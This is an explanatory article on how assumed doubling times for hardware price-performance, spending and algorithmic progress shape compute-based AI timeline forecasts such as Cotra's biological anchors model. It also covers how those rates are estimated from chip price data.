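# How assumed doubling times change compute forecasts

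## Compute forecasts and the terms they use

A compute forecast uses the price of computation to estimate when advanced AI will become possible. Developers train modern AI systems by running an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised chips, and they have mostly made systems more capable by running more of it. A forecaster can therefore estimate a date by guessing how much arithmetic a future system would need and calculating when someone could afford that much, assuming computing gets cheaper at a steady rate.

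A compute forecast depends largely on how fast computing is assumed to get cheaper and how much total improvement is assumed to be possible before the trend stops. Forecasters usually express the speed as a halving or doubling time and the total as a ceiling. Changing either assumption can move a forecast by decades.

The best-known compute forecast is the biological anchors model, which Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, released in September 2020 in *Draft report on AI timelines*. It forecasts the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution. Its headline date, in the 2050s, no longer seems plausible, according to the later review *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, but forecasters still use its parts. For instance, Epoch AI's *Direct Approach interactive model* has four adjustable components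 (investment in training, hardware price-performance, algorithmic progress and the computation required), all of which have counterparts in Cotra's model.

### Units and conversions

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single multiplication of two decimal numbers. The size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Training Google's language model PaLM took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, according to the summary of Cotra's report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. FLOP/s measures speed, in floating-point operations per second, and is easy to confuse with FLOP in print.

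Price-performance is the amount of computation one dollar buys, measured in FLOP per dollar. Suppose a chip can reach 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, rents for $1 an hour and uses a third of its capacity for useful work. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so a dollar buys 10¹⁴ × 3,600 ÷ 3, or 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. The rent and the one-third utilisation are the values Cotra used in 2020. If engineers raise utilisation to a half, price-performance rises by 50% with no change in the chip.

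Estimates of FLOP per dollar can change for reasons other than better chips, which matters when comparing sources. In 2022, Cotra raised her figure for 2025 to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, nearly ten times her original one, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which Rose Hadshar wrote with the Forecasting Research Institute. Cotra's reasons were a better chip, the discounts that big companies get, and improved utilisation.

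Other datasets use different definitions. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* measures FLOP/s per dollar, which has to be multiplied by a period of use to give FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI's later data on chip performance per dollar uses the purchase price of the accelerator card or module and excludes the rest of the server. Levels of performance per dollar don't carry over from one definition to another, but rates of improvement can if rents, purchase prices, utilisation and chip lifetimes keep roughly the same relation to each other.

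If a quantity doubles every T years, it grows by a factor of 2^(1/T) each year and 2^(t/T) over t years. An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. Since log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.301, one doubling is about 0.301 OOM, and the quantity gains about 0.301/T OOM a year.

| Doubling time T (years) | Yearly factor for FLOP per dollar | Yearly fall in price | OOM per year | Years per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 50% | 0.301 | 3.3 |
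| 2 | 1.41 | 29% | 0.151 | 6.6 |
| 2.5 | 1.32 | 24% | 0.120 | 8.3 |
| 3.5 | 1.22 | 18% | 0.086 | 11.6 |
| 7.5 | 1.10 | 9% | 0.040 | 24.9 |

The price per FLOP halves in the same time that price-performance (FLOP per dollar) doubles, because one is the reciprocal of the other. Their yearly percentage changes differ, though. At T = 2.5, the price falls by 24% a year while FLOP per dollar rises by 32%, so a forecaster who mistakes one figure for the other will get the wrong T.

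A ceiling can be a level ("at most 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar") or a distance in orders of magnitude ("at most 6 OOM"). A distance is meaningful only with a starting year and a starting value.

### The biological anchors model

Cotra asks separately how much computation it would take to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020 and how much computation a developer can afford in each later year.

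Nobody had trained such a system, so for the first question Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and estimated how much computation it took to "train" one. That training could mean one childhood or the whole of evolution, so she used six interpretations, called anchors, each with its own probability distribution over FLOP.

Three of them start from a neural network that does about as much computation as the brain for each second's worth of data. They differ in the effective horizon, roughly the amount of data it takes to tell whether a change to the network helped or hurt. The effect of a change is clear at once when a network is learning to predict the next word, but it might take months to appear when a network is learning to run a research project, and testing each change then takes far more computation.

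| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Requirement halves every | Most it can fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 3.5 years | 2 OOM |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 3 years | 2 OOM |
| Genome | Network with as many adjustable numbers as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10³³ | 3 years | 3 OOM |
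| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2 years | 3 OOM |
| Long horizon | Brain-like network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 2 years | 4 OOM |
| Evolution | All neural computation since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 2 years | 5 OOM |

These are Cotra's own rounded medians. Epoch AI centres the short horizon on 10³² and the long horizon on 10³⁷. Each differs from Cotra's median by a factor of ten, which is small compared with the gaps between the anchors. Cotra put 65% of her weight on the three neural-network anchors together, 10% each on genome and evolution, and 5% on lifetime. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every anchor is far too low.

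Blending the six gives the requirement distribution. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* puts its range of non-negligible probability at 10²⁴ to 10⁵⁰ FLOP, or 26 orders of magnitude. The probability for a given year is the share of this distribution at or below the compute a developer can afford by then.

Three trends determine what is affordable: the price of hardware, willingness to spend, and algorithmic progress. They multiply:

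effective compute = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since 2020

Effective compute is physical computation scaled up to account for better algorithms. Cotra accounts for the same progress by leaving the FLOP count unadjusted and lowering the compute requirement over time. This lets the requirement fall at a different rate for each anchor, which a single multiplier cannot do. She reasoned that a requirement that is already low, as under the lifetime anchor, has less room to fall.

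Her inputs for 2025 to 2100 are these:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Halving time of the price of computation | 2.5 years |
| Maximum FLOP per dollar | 10²⁴ |
| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion (2020 dollars) |
| Doubling time of spending on the largest run | 2 years |
| Limit on spending | 1% of the GDP of the largest national economy |
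| Growth of that GDP | 3% a year |
| Halving time of the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years, by anchor |

The projection begins in 2025 because Cotra expected a short burst of faster spending before then. With these values, a developer in 2025 can buy 10⁹ × 4 × 10¹⁷ = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about 160 times the compute used to train PaLM. The median for the medium-horizon anchor is 7.9 OOM above that 2025 figure, and the three trends together have to close the gap.

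When quantities multiply, their growth rates in OOM per year add. Hardware contributes 0.120 and spending 0.151. Algorithms add another 0.151 for an anchor whose requirement halves every two years. The total is 0.42 OOM a year, so effective compute doubles about every eight and a half months, even though no single trend doubles in less than two years. Adding or averaging the individual doubling times would give the wrong answer.

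That pace holds only at the start. *Transformative AI and Compute* explains that Cotra models each trend as a logistic curve, which is close to exponential at first and then slows as it nears a limit. For hardware, the limit is 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, which is 2.5 million times the 2025 value, or 6.4 OOM higher. (Summaries of the model usually round this to 6.) Without a limit, FLOP per dollar would double every 2.5 years, giving 30 doublings in 75 years, or about 9 OOM. The limit therefore removes at least 2.6 OOM of growth by 2100.

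The limit on spending differs in that it rises over time. It is set at 1% of the economy, so it grows with the economy at 3% a year and doubles about every 23 years. Once spending reaches the limit, its doubling time lengthens from 2 years to about 23, and nearly all further progress has to come from falling prices and better algorithms.

Hadshar lists the doubling time of spending as 2.5 years in her comparison, but Cotra's report, which she quotes, gives about two years. Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and $100 billion in 2040. That hundredfold rise is 6.64 doublings in 15 years, or one every 2.26 years, so either figure is a defensible rounding.

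Cotra also published a template spreadsheet for readers to enter their own values. The blank version weights all six anchors equally and assumes no algorithmic improvement. These settings are placeholders, so the unchanged template does not produce Cotra's own forecast.

She meant the numbers less seriously than their later fame suggests. She spent most of her effort on the distribution for the compute requirement and little on the trends. In the report, she called the hardware forecasts the estimates "most likely to be knowably mistaken", and the 2.5-year doubling time was a compromise between a faster historical pace and a slower recent one. The report also uses a single value for each trend, but a full distribution for the requirement.

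### Affordability and arrival

The model estimates the probability that some AI project can obtain enough computation. Hadshar reports that, with Cotra's inputs, this probability is about 8% by 2030, 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. People often quote such figures as the probability that transformative AI will exist by those dates, which requires a further inference.

The model assumes that computing power is the bottleneck. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, a plain-language account of the model, explains this to mean that if someone could pay for the training run, transformative AI would probably follow. He adds that a developer also has to hire researchers, run experiments and, perhaps hardest, find a way to give the system a huge number of tries at the task that matters. It isn't obvious how anyone would set up a million attempts at a scientific career. If that proves too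 difficult, the computation could be affordable for years without leading to transformative AI.

Transformative AI could also arrive before the date forecast for one big training run. Karnofsky suggests that researchers might find methods that need far less computation, or combine many specialised systems instead of doing a single giant run. Epoch AI similarly calls the date for such a run a "soft upper bound" on the date for transformative AI, because one big run is an unusually brute-force way to get there. Cotra thought her model overstated the chances of transformative AI in the near term, when unforeseen obstacles such as regulation could intervene, and understated them in the long term, by when the field would probably have found other routes.

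A commenter on Cotra's *Draft report on AI timelines* argued that someone who thinks the bottleneck is data rather than compute can still use the framework. They would put much of the requirement distribution far to the right and replace the trend for algorithms with one for data gathering. The arithmetic works, but the horizontal axis no longer measures what a dollar of hardware buys, and the halving time of the price of computation, which is the best-measured input, has little effect on the answer.

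Karnofsky returned to the distinction in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, which responds to criticism of the model by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Karnofsky thought much of the criticism was aimed at assumptions the report did not make, including some about how its compute estimates relate to an overall view of timelines.

The probability that the computation for transformative AI will be attainable by a given year can differ greatly from the probability of transformative AI by that year. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests, predicted hardware prices, training costs and algorithmic efficiency. Hadshar put the superforecasters' median answers into Cotra's model and got a probability of about 35% that the computation would be attainable by 2070. When asked directly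 for the probability of transformative AI by 2070, the superforecasters gave a median of 3.75%.

Part of that gap comes from the survey's definition, which required world GDP to rise more than 15% above its previous peak in a single year. Another part probably comes from the requirement distribution, which the superforecasters never forecast and, judging by their comments, would not have accepted. The rest presumably reflects doubt that buying the required computation would produce transformative AI. Hadshar's data cannot separate these causes, but presenting the 35% as the superforecasters' own probability of transformative AI would overstate it about ninefold.

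## Calculating an arrival date from a doubling time

A forecaster who has a doubling time for each trend can find the arrival date with one subtraction and one division. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* calls this "a matter of simple division", which is right if the quantities are expressed in orders of magnitude. Dividing the gap between affordable and required computation by the growth rate then gives the time until arrival, just as dividing a distance by a speed gives a travel time.

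### The date formula

1. Take the base-10 logarithm of the required FLOP and subtract the logarithm of the FLOP a developer can afford in the starting year. The result is the gap, G, in OOM.
2. Turn each trend's doubling or halving time T into a yearly rate of 0.301/T OOM, and add up the rates.
3. Divide the gap by the total rate.

years to wait = G ÷ (0.301/T₁ + 0.301/T₂ + …)

With Cotra's values, a $1 billion budget buys 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If training transformative AI takes 10³¹ FLOP, her median for the short-horizon anchor, it needs 25,000 times as much compute as that budget buys. The gap is 4.4 orders of magnitude, or 14.6 doublings.

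If hardware alone improves and the budget stays at $1 billion, the price of computation has to halve 14.6 times. With a halving time of 2.5 years, that takes about 37 years. The table below gives the wait for three hardware halving times, first with hardware alone, then with spending that doubles every two years without limit, and finally with algorithms that also halve the computation required every 2.5 years.

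| Trends included | Hardware halves in 2 years | 2.5 years | 3.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 29 years | 37 years | 51 years |
| Hardware and spending | 15 years | 16 years | 19 years |
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 10 years | 11 years | 12 years |

Assuming a hardware doubling time of 3.5 years instead of 2 delays the arrival date by 22 years if the calculation includes only hardware, but by about two years if it includes all three trends.

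The requirement and the budget have to refer to the same year. Cotra's requirement is for 2020 algorithms, while her budget is for 2025. If the requirement had halved every 2.5 years since 2020, it would be four times lower by 2025, and the gap would be 3.8 OOM instead of 4.4. With all three trends running, this shortens the wait by about a year and a half.

The formula also assumes that every rate holds until the gap closes. In the 19-year case, the budget has to double more than nine times, to about $630 billion. Spending would reach Cotra's limit before then. Based on an American economy of about $21 trillion in 2020, that limit would be roughly $430 billion by 2044. A ceiling on hardware can also stop growth before the gap closes.

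Each extra OOM in the compute requirement delays the arrival date by 1/r years, where r is the total rate in OOMs per year. The delay is 8.3 years with hardware alone (at a 2.5-year halving time) and 2.6 years with all three trends. Cotra's and Epoch AI's medians for the short-horizon anchor differ by a factor of ten, or one OOM, so switching from one to the other changes the arrival date by these same amounts.

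People were making this sort of calculation long before Cotra. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces it to the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1970 combined an estimate of the number of neurons in the brain with the trend towards smaller components. He projected an intelligent machine in 1993, give or take ten years.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) includes enough numbers to check its dates. Bostrom compared the speed of the fastest supercomputer in December 1997, 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, with two estimates of the brain's speed. The higher estimate, about 10¹⁷, came from counting neurons, connections and signals. The lower, 10¹⁴, came from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated the computation needed to do the retina's job and scaled it up to the whole brain.

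| Brain estimate (operations per second) | Doublings needed | Date if speed doubles every 12 months | Date if it doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 6.1 | 2004 | 2007 |
| 10¹⁷ | 16.0 | 2014 | 2022 |

Bostrom's own dates were 2004 and 2008 for the lower estimate and about 2015 and 2024 for the higher one, so he seems to have rounded the formula's dates up a little. He also remarked that raising the requirement by an order of magnitude would add only three to five years, which is how long the 3.3 doublings in an order of magnitude take at 12 or 18 months each.

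The doubling times differ by six months in both rows, but this changes the arrival date by three years in the first and eight in the second. An error in the doubling time is repeated with each doubling, so it shifts the date more when the gap is large. Bostrom also doubted that Moore's law, the trend he was extrapolating, had much predictive power beyond about fifteen years, and both dates for the higher estimate are further out than that.

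### The share-of-growth rule

The example suggests a general rule for how much any one trend matters. Write r for the yearly rate of one trend and R for the total of all the rates. If that trend's doubling time gets 1% longer, r falls by about 1%. The total falls by only 1% × r/R, because the other trends are unaffected. The wait is G/R, so it rises by about the same percentage as the total falls:

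% change in wait ≈ % change in one trend's doubling time × that trend's share of total growth

The share is r/R, with both rates in OOM per year. Lengthening the hardware halving time by 10%, from 2.5 to 2.75 years, gives these results:

| Trends included | Hardware's share of growth | Increase by the rule | Exact wait, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware only | 100% | 10% | 36.5 → 40.2 years |
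| Hardware and spending | 44% | 4.4% | 16.2 → 16.9 years |
| Hardware, spending and algorithms | 31% | 3.1% | 11.2 → 11.6 years |

The same 10% error shifts the arrival date by more than three and a half years when hardware accounts for all the growth, but by about four months when hardware accounts for less than a third of it. The shift is smaller in the second case because the other trends reduce the error's percentage effect and shorten the wait it applies to.

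Suppose a forecaster assumes a hardware halving time of 2.5 years and it turns out to be 3.5. If all three trends are running, hardware is 0.39 OOM behind schedule after 11.2 years, when the gap should have closed. The three trends together add 0.36 OOM a year, so they make up the shortfall in 1.1 years. With hardware alone, the gap should have closed after 36.5 years, and by then the shortfall is 1.26 OOM. At 0.086 OOM a year, hardware takes nearly 15 more years to make that up.

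The rule is only accurate for small changes. Going from 2.5 to 3.5 years is a 40% increase, and with all three trends the rule predicts a 12% longer wait when the true figure is just under 10%. It overstates the delay because hardware's share shrinks as hardware slows down. For a change of any size, multiply the wait by

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/k)

where s is the trend's original share and k is the new doubling time divided by the old one. Even if hardware stopped improving altogether, the wait in the three-trend example would rise only from 11.2 to 16.2 years, since spending and algorithms would still be growing. Large speed-ups err in the other direction. Cutting the hardware halving time in half shortens the wait by 24%, against the rule's 15%.

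Shares also change over time, so a factor with a small share now may matter more later. In the example, hardware's share rises from 31% to 47% once spending reaches Cotra's limit and grows at only 3% a year. An error in the hardware rate that hardly mattered while budgets were growing quickly then matters much more.

### Shares at recent growth rates

Recent growth has been much faster than in the example, and hardware has supplied a smaller share of it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* puts growth in training compute for frontier language models at 0.7 OOM a year since 2020, and growth in chip performance per dollar at 0.17 OOM a year since 2023. The 0.7 already includes the hardware gains, so adding the two figures would count those gains twice. Training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year, or 0.54 OOM. Adding the 0.17 OOM from hardware gives 0.71, which is close to 0.7 even though the figures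 cover different periods.

Algorithmic progress does have to be added, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an estimate of about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 two years later. Threefold a year is 0.48 orders of magnitude (OOM), which brings the total to about 1.18 OOM a year. Hardware accounts for around 15% of that total.

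*From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies the same three factors and estimates that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, which it describes as conservative. Tenfold is one OOM, so the 4.4 OOM gap would take 4.4 years to close at that rate, or 3.7 years at the 1.18 OOM a year calculated above.

At those rates, uncertainty about how fast chips improve has little effect on the date. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years. A doubling time of 2.3 years instead of 1.7 would add about two months to the 3.7-year wait, if spending and algorithms keep their pace. If hardware were the only source of growth, the same change would add nearly nine years.

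But the 3.7-year figure depends heavily on spending. A $1 billion budget growing 3.5-fold a year would pass $100 billion before the gap closed. A forecaster who doubts that anyone will pay for a run that expensive can't use the 15% share to dismiss the hardware rate.

### Comparing forecasts at a fixed date

A forecaster can also fix the year and calculate how much more computation a dollar will buy by then. The growth factor over t years is 2^(t/T), and the choice of doubling time T appears to make a much larger difference in this form.

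Each halving time in the next table has some basis. Two years is the usual doubling time in Moore's law, although that law describes the number of transistors on a chip, not FLOP per dollar. Cotra chose 2.5 years. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* argued for a figure closer to 3.5 years, citing a measurement by the research organisation Median Group over the preceding decade, and gave an 80% chance that Cotra's hardware milestones were too optimistic.

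Hadshar inferred the 4.1-year halving time from the superforecasters' median price forecasts for 2024 and 2050 in the 2022 tournament, where they were not asked for a halving time. Hadshar attributes most of the long-run difference from Cotra to doubts about whether new technologies such as optical computing will lower prices substantially.

| Halving time | Where it comes from | Extra computation per dollar after 25 years | Gain in OOM |
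|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Moore's law | 5,800 times | 3.8 |
| 2.5 years | Cotra | 1,000 times | 3.0 |
| 3.5 years | Median Group | 140 times | 2.2 |
| 4.1 years | Superforecasters | 70 times | 1.8 |

The fastest and slowest forecasts differ by a factor of about 85. The same disagreement is just under 2 OOM, which sounds less alarming. Both descriptions are correct, but they behave differently as the horizon gets longer. Dividing one growth factor by another gives

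ratio = 2^(t × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂))

The number of years is in the exponent, so the ratio grows exponentially. Taking the logarithm brings it down, and the gap in OOM is 0.301 × t × (1/T₁ − 1/T₂), which is proportional to t. For halving times of 2.5 and 3.5 years:

| Horizon | Ratio between the forecasts | Gap in OOM |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 2.2 | 0.34 |
| 25 years | 7.2 | 0.86 |
| 50 years | 53 | 1.72 |

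The ratio doubles every 8.75 years for this pair. Going from 25 to 50 years squares the ratio but doubles the gap in OOM. The gap in OOM is usually more useful, because the requirement distribution is spread over orders of magnitude, and a forecaster finds how much probability extra computation adds by moving along that scale.

The halving times enter the formula only through the difference between their reciprocals, 1/T₁ − 1/T₂, so a half-year change matters more when the halving time is short. Going from 2 to 2.5 years cuts the 25-year gain by a factor of almost six, while going from 3.5 to 4.1 years, a slightly bigger step, cuts it by a factor of two. For the same reason, a forecaster who wants a middle value between two halving times should average the rates, 1/T. The midpoint of 2 and 4.1 years is 3.05 years, which gives a 290-fold gain over 25 years. Averaging the rates gives a halving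 time of 2.7 years and a 630-fold gain, which is halfway between the two forecasts in orders of magnitude.

The calculation can also be done in reverse, from a total gain to the halving time it implies. *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises Cotra's view that hardware could improve about 144-fold in roughly 20 years. Better transistors contribute a factor of 3, chip designs specialised for deep learning a factor of 6, and three separate cost savings a factor of 2 each. A 144-fold gain is 7.2 doublings, so the implied halving time is 2.8 years. Her headline halving time of 2.5 years would give a 256-fold gain over the same period. The two halving times are close, so the list gives some support to the headline rate, although every factor in it is a rough guess.

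Actual prices don't follow smooth curves, so they can move above and below two forecasts that differ by a steady amount each year. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how much each kind of error contributes. They modelled the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm changes by a constant amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. They tested the model by making forecasts from past data for 53 technologies, including transistors and computer memory.

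In this model, the forecast error in the logarithm has two sources. Misjudging the yearly rate causes an error that grows in proportion to the horizon, like the gaps in the table above. The accumulated shocks add an error whose typical size grows only with the square root of the horizon. If a forecaster estimates the rate from m yearly changes in cost and forecasts t years ahead, the expected squared error is proportional to t + t²/m. The t²/m term comes from the misjudged rate and makes up t/(m + t) of the total.

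With ten years of data, a misjudged rate accounts for 9% of the expected squared error in a forecast one year ahead and 71% in a forecast 25 years ahead.

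## Estimating the rate of cost decline from data

Published estimates of how long it takes for a dollar to buy twice as much computing range from about 1.5 years to almost 4.5. Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers chose to measure. They usually use the same method, which is to plot the logarithm of price-performance against each chip's release date, fit a straight line, and convert its slope into a doubling time.

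Before fitting the line, a researcher has to decide what counts as the price, which operations count as performance, which chips to include and which years to cover. Changing just one of these choices can shift the doubling time by a year or more.

### What counts as the price

Chip makers tend to advertise speed, which improves faster than speed per dollar. Nvidia's GB300 is roughly 200 times as fast as its 2016 P100, but Epoch AI estimates that it costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. Over the nine years between them, speed doubled every 1.2 years and speed per dollar every 1.7 years. "Huang's law", the claim by Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang that graphics processing units (GPUs) improve 25-fold every five years, also describes only speed.

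Adjusting for inflation makes a smaller difference. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar has grown by 49% a year since 2023 in constant dollars, a doubling time of 1.7 years. Without the adjustment, it has grown by 45% a year, a doubling time of 1.9 years. A forecaster who states future budgets in constant dollars, as Cotra did, needs the constant-dollar rate.

Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) converts purchase prices to FLOP per dollar by spreading each price over two years of use, following Cotra. Some chips, such as Google's TPUs, were available only to rent, so for those the paper uses Google Cloud's rental price in July 2023 and assumes that 40% of it was profit. If the true margin was different, every rented chip is too high or too low on the graph by the same factor. That would tilt the fitted line if most of the rented chips came out late in the period.

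Training runs also need servers and networks. To include the server for leading data-centre GPUs, Epoch AI divides the price of a complete eight-GPU Nvidia server by eight. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) priced whole clusters in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. They fitted trends to 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten most powerful AI supercomputers when they started operating, between 2019 and early 2025. If they couldn't find a reported cost, they multiplied the price of the chips by 1.64 for the rest of the server, by 1.23 for networking between servers, and by 0.85 for a bulk discount, which comes to about 1.7 times the chip price. Performance per dollar of cluster cost grew 1.36-fold a year for 16-bit arithmetic, doubling every 2.3 years.

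Applying the same factor of 1.7 to every system raises the cost estimates but doesn't change the slope, so the whole-cluster trend for these systems is a trend in chip prices. The true factor may have changed over time, though. Pilz and colleagues cite an analysts' estimate that implies a 33% discount for Microsoft. If the typical discount on the biggest clusters had grown from 15% to 33% over the six years, the doubling time would be about 2.0 years instead of 2.3. Companies negotiate these prices privately, so outsiders can't rule this out. Pilz and colleagues think their estimate for any one cluster could be off by a factor of three, but errors that don't grow or shrink over time mostly cancel out in the trend.

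These prices are all for hardware. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) leaves out electricity, cooling and infrastructure, which are expensive. Pilz and colleagues cite a data centre construction cost of $11.7 million per megawatt. At that price, a building for xAI's 300-megawatt Colossus cluster would add about $3.5 billion to their $7 billion estimate for its hardware.

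Including power and buildings would change the level of price-performance much more than its rate of growth. In the leading clusters, performance per watt grew 1.34-fold a year, almost exactly as fast as performance per dollar of hardware. Power and buildings therefore stayed at roughly the same share of total cost, assuming that electricity and construction prices held steady. The two rates differed more over the longer period covered by Epoch AI's 2023 analysis, which found that the energy efficiency of machine-learning chips doubled every 3.0 years and their price-performance every 2.1 years. At those rates, hardware prices alone would exaggerate how fast computing got cheaper.

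The price also depends on who is buying. Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay a manufacturing partner to make them, while Nvidia's customers also pay for Nvidia's profit. Epoch AI prices each chip at the cost to its main owner. By that measure, Google's TPU v6e delivered about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300 at the end of 2025. A developer that switched from Nvidia's chips to its own could get a similar one-time gain without any improvement in chip technology.

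### Which operations count

Chips do arithmetic faster with shorter numbers. AI developers used to train with 32-bit numbers, then moved to 16-bit ones and now partly use 8-bit ones. Epoch AI found that, compared with ordinary 32-bit numbers, chips run about 8 times as fast with 16-bit numbers on tensor cores (circuits built for multiplying matrices) and about 13 times as fast with 8-bit integers.

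The choice of number format can greatly change the estimated trend. Bergal (2019) found that GPU price-performance doubled every 4.4 years for 32-bit numbers and every 3.0 years for 16-bit numbers. For 16-bit fused multiply-add, which combines a multiplication and an addition in one step, it doubled every 1.8 years. Over ten years, these rates give improvements of about 5-fold, 10-fold and 47-fold.

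The 1.8-year figure is the weakest of the three, because Bergal had only nine data points for it. Epoch AI used 91 GPUs and got 2.3 years for 16-bit arithmetic, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7 to 3.6 years. That interval is too wide to show any difference from the 32-bit trend.

A change of number format can make a trend look much faster than it is. Suppose that 32-bit price-performance doubles every 2.3 years, and that developers switch to 16-bit tensor cores once in ten years and gain a factor of 8. A line from the 32-bit chips at the start to the 16-bit chips at the end would show 7.3 doublings instead of 4.3, and a doubling time of 1.4 years. Extending the line for another decade would assume that a second switch gains another factor of 8, but there is a limit to how short number formats can get.

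Pilz and colleagues report that performance per dollar grew 1.36-fold a year for 16-bit arithmetic, doubling every 2.3 years. If each cluster is credited with its fastest 32-, 16- or 8-bit format, performance per dollar grew 1.51-fold a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Over the whole period, the difference compounds to a factor of about 1.9, roughly the gain from halving the number of bits once.

Epoch AI's current doubling time is also 1.7 years, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. Epoch AI multiplies the number of operations per second by the number of bits in each, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores the same. Its estimate therefore shows rapid growth even without the usual gain from shorter numbers. A forecaster who expects numbers to keep getting shorter could add that gain to Epoch AI's rate, but adding it to the faster of Pilz and colleagues'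 rates would count it twice.

These figures all come from manufacturers' specifications, which give a chip's maximum performance. In training, developers typically get 20% to 70% of that, according to Epoch AI's 2023 analysis. Going from 20% to 70% would make the same hardware 3.5 times as productive, or almost two doublings, but would leave little room for further gains.

Epoch AI found that the arithmetic speed of machine-learning chips doubled every 2.3 years, while their memory capacity and bandwidth doubled only about every four years. If a chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, the trend in FLOP per dollar will overstate how fast the work gets cheaper.

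Measuring performance in FLOP can also undervalue a chip. Pilz and colleagues note that the fast memory in Nvidia's H20 lets it match the H100 on some inference workloads, which are jobs that run a trained model. Yet the H20 has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic performance and, on Epoch AI's figures, about a third of its performance per dollar. These figures imply that an H20 costs a bit less than half as much as an H100, so it's about twice as good value for those workloads.

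The same problem affects estimates of total capacity. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. FLOP per dollar is a reasonable measure for forecasting training, but forecasting the cost of running AI workers requires a measure that accounts for memory.

### Which chips count

Epoch AI studied 470 GPUs released from 2006 to 2021 and found that their price-performance doubled every 2.46 years. The doubling time was 2.95 years for the GPUs with the best price-performance in each month, and 2.07 years for the 26 GPUs used in notable machine-learning work. Over 25 years, a doubling time of 2.07 years gives about 12 times as much improvement as one of 2.95 years.

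The price-performance of chips used for machine learning improved faster than that of the best chips available, partly because researchers got better at choosing chips. The older machine-learning GPUs were mediocre value for their time, while the newer ones were among the best. Catching up made their trend steeper, but this can't continue once researchers are already buying the best chips. Epoch AI concluded that a 2-year doubling time was too aggressive and recommended about 2.5 years. With only 26 machine-learning GPUs, the difference between their trend and that of the full set was not statistically significant.

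The chip with the best price-performance isn't always useful for training. In Epoch AI's 2023 analysis, the chip with the best 32-bit price-performance was the AMD Radeon RX 7900 XTX, a consumer graphics card. Consumer cards often lack the fast connections that a large cluster needs. In the same analysis, Epoch AI estimated a doubling time of 2.1 years for 33 machine-learning chips, with an interval of 1.6 to 2.9 years, and 2.5 years for GPUs in general.

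Epoch AI's newest series weights chips by sales instead of relying on a representative chip. For each quarter from 2023 through 2025, Epoch AI divided the total performance of all AI chips sold by what buyers spent on them. This is probably the best match for what developers pay, although chips that have been sold may not be running yet.

Most of the growth in this series comes from buyers switching to newer chips. The H100's performance per dollar rose by only about 25% in three years, partly because its price fell. Over the same period, average performance per dollar rose about 2.5-fold as Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips took over the market.

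### Which years count

Those switches happen in bursts, so a short series can give very different doubling times depending on the dates and method used. Chips bought in 2024 delivered 23% more performance per dollar than chips bought in 2023, which implies a doubling time of 3.3 years. The improvement from 2024 to 2025 was 91%, which implies 1.1 years. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives 2.1 years, and fitting a line through all twelve quarters gives Epoch AI's estimate of 1.7 years.

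The fitted line uses more of the data and is the better estimate, but its 90% confidence interval of 1.4 to 2.3 years is probably too narrow. Neighbouring quarters contain mostly the same chips, so twelve quarters provide much less information than twelve independent measurements. The series also covers only about one full change of chip generation.

Cotra faced the same problem over a longer period. Moore's law implied a doubling time of one to two years and described progress fairly well until the mid-2000s, but from 2008 to 2018 she put it at three to four years. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, similarly found a doubling time of 3.7 years for the cheapest hardware, with no sign of a slowdown by early 2017. Cotra gave three reasons for settling on 2.5 years:

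1. Recent data is usually more informative than old data, and the slowdown probably reflected diminishing returns in chip manufacturing.
2. The faster trend had lasted much longer and had survived more than one change in the underlying technology. She didn't think a single slow decade should determine a forecast several times as long.
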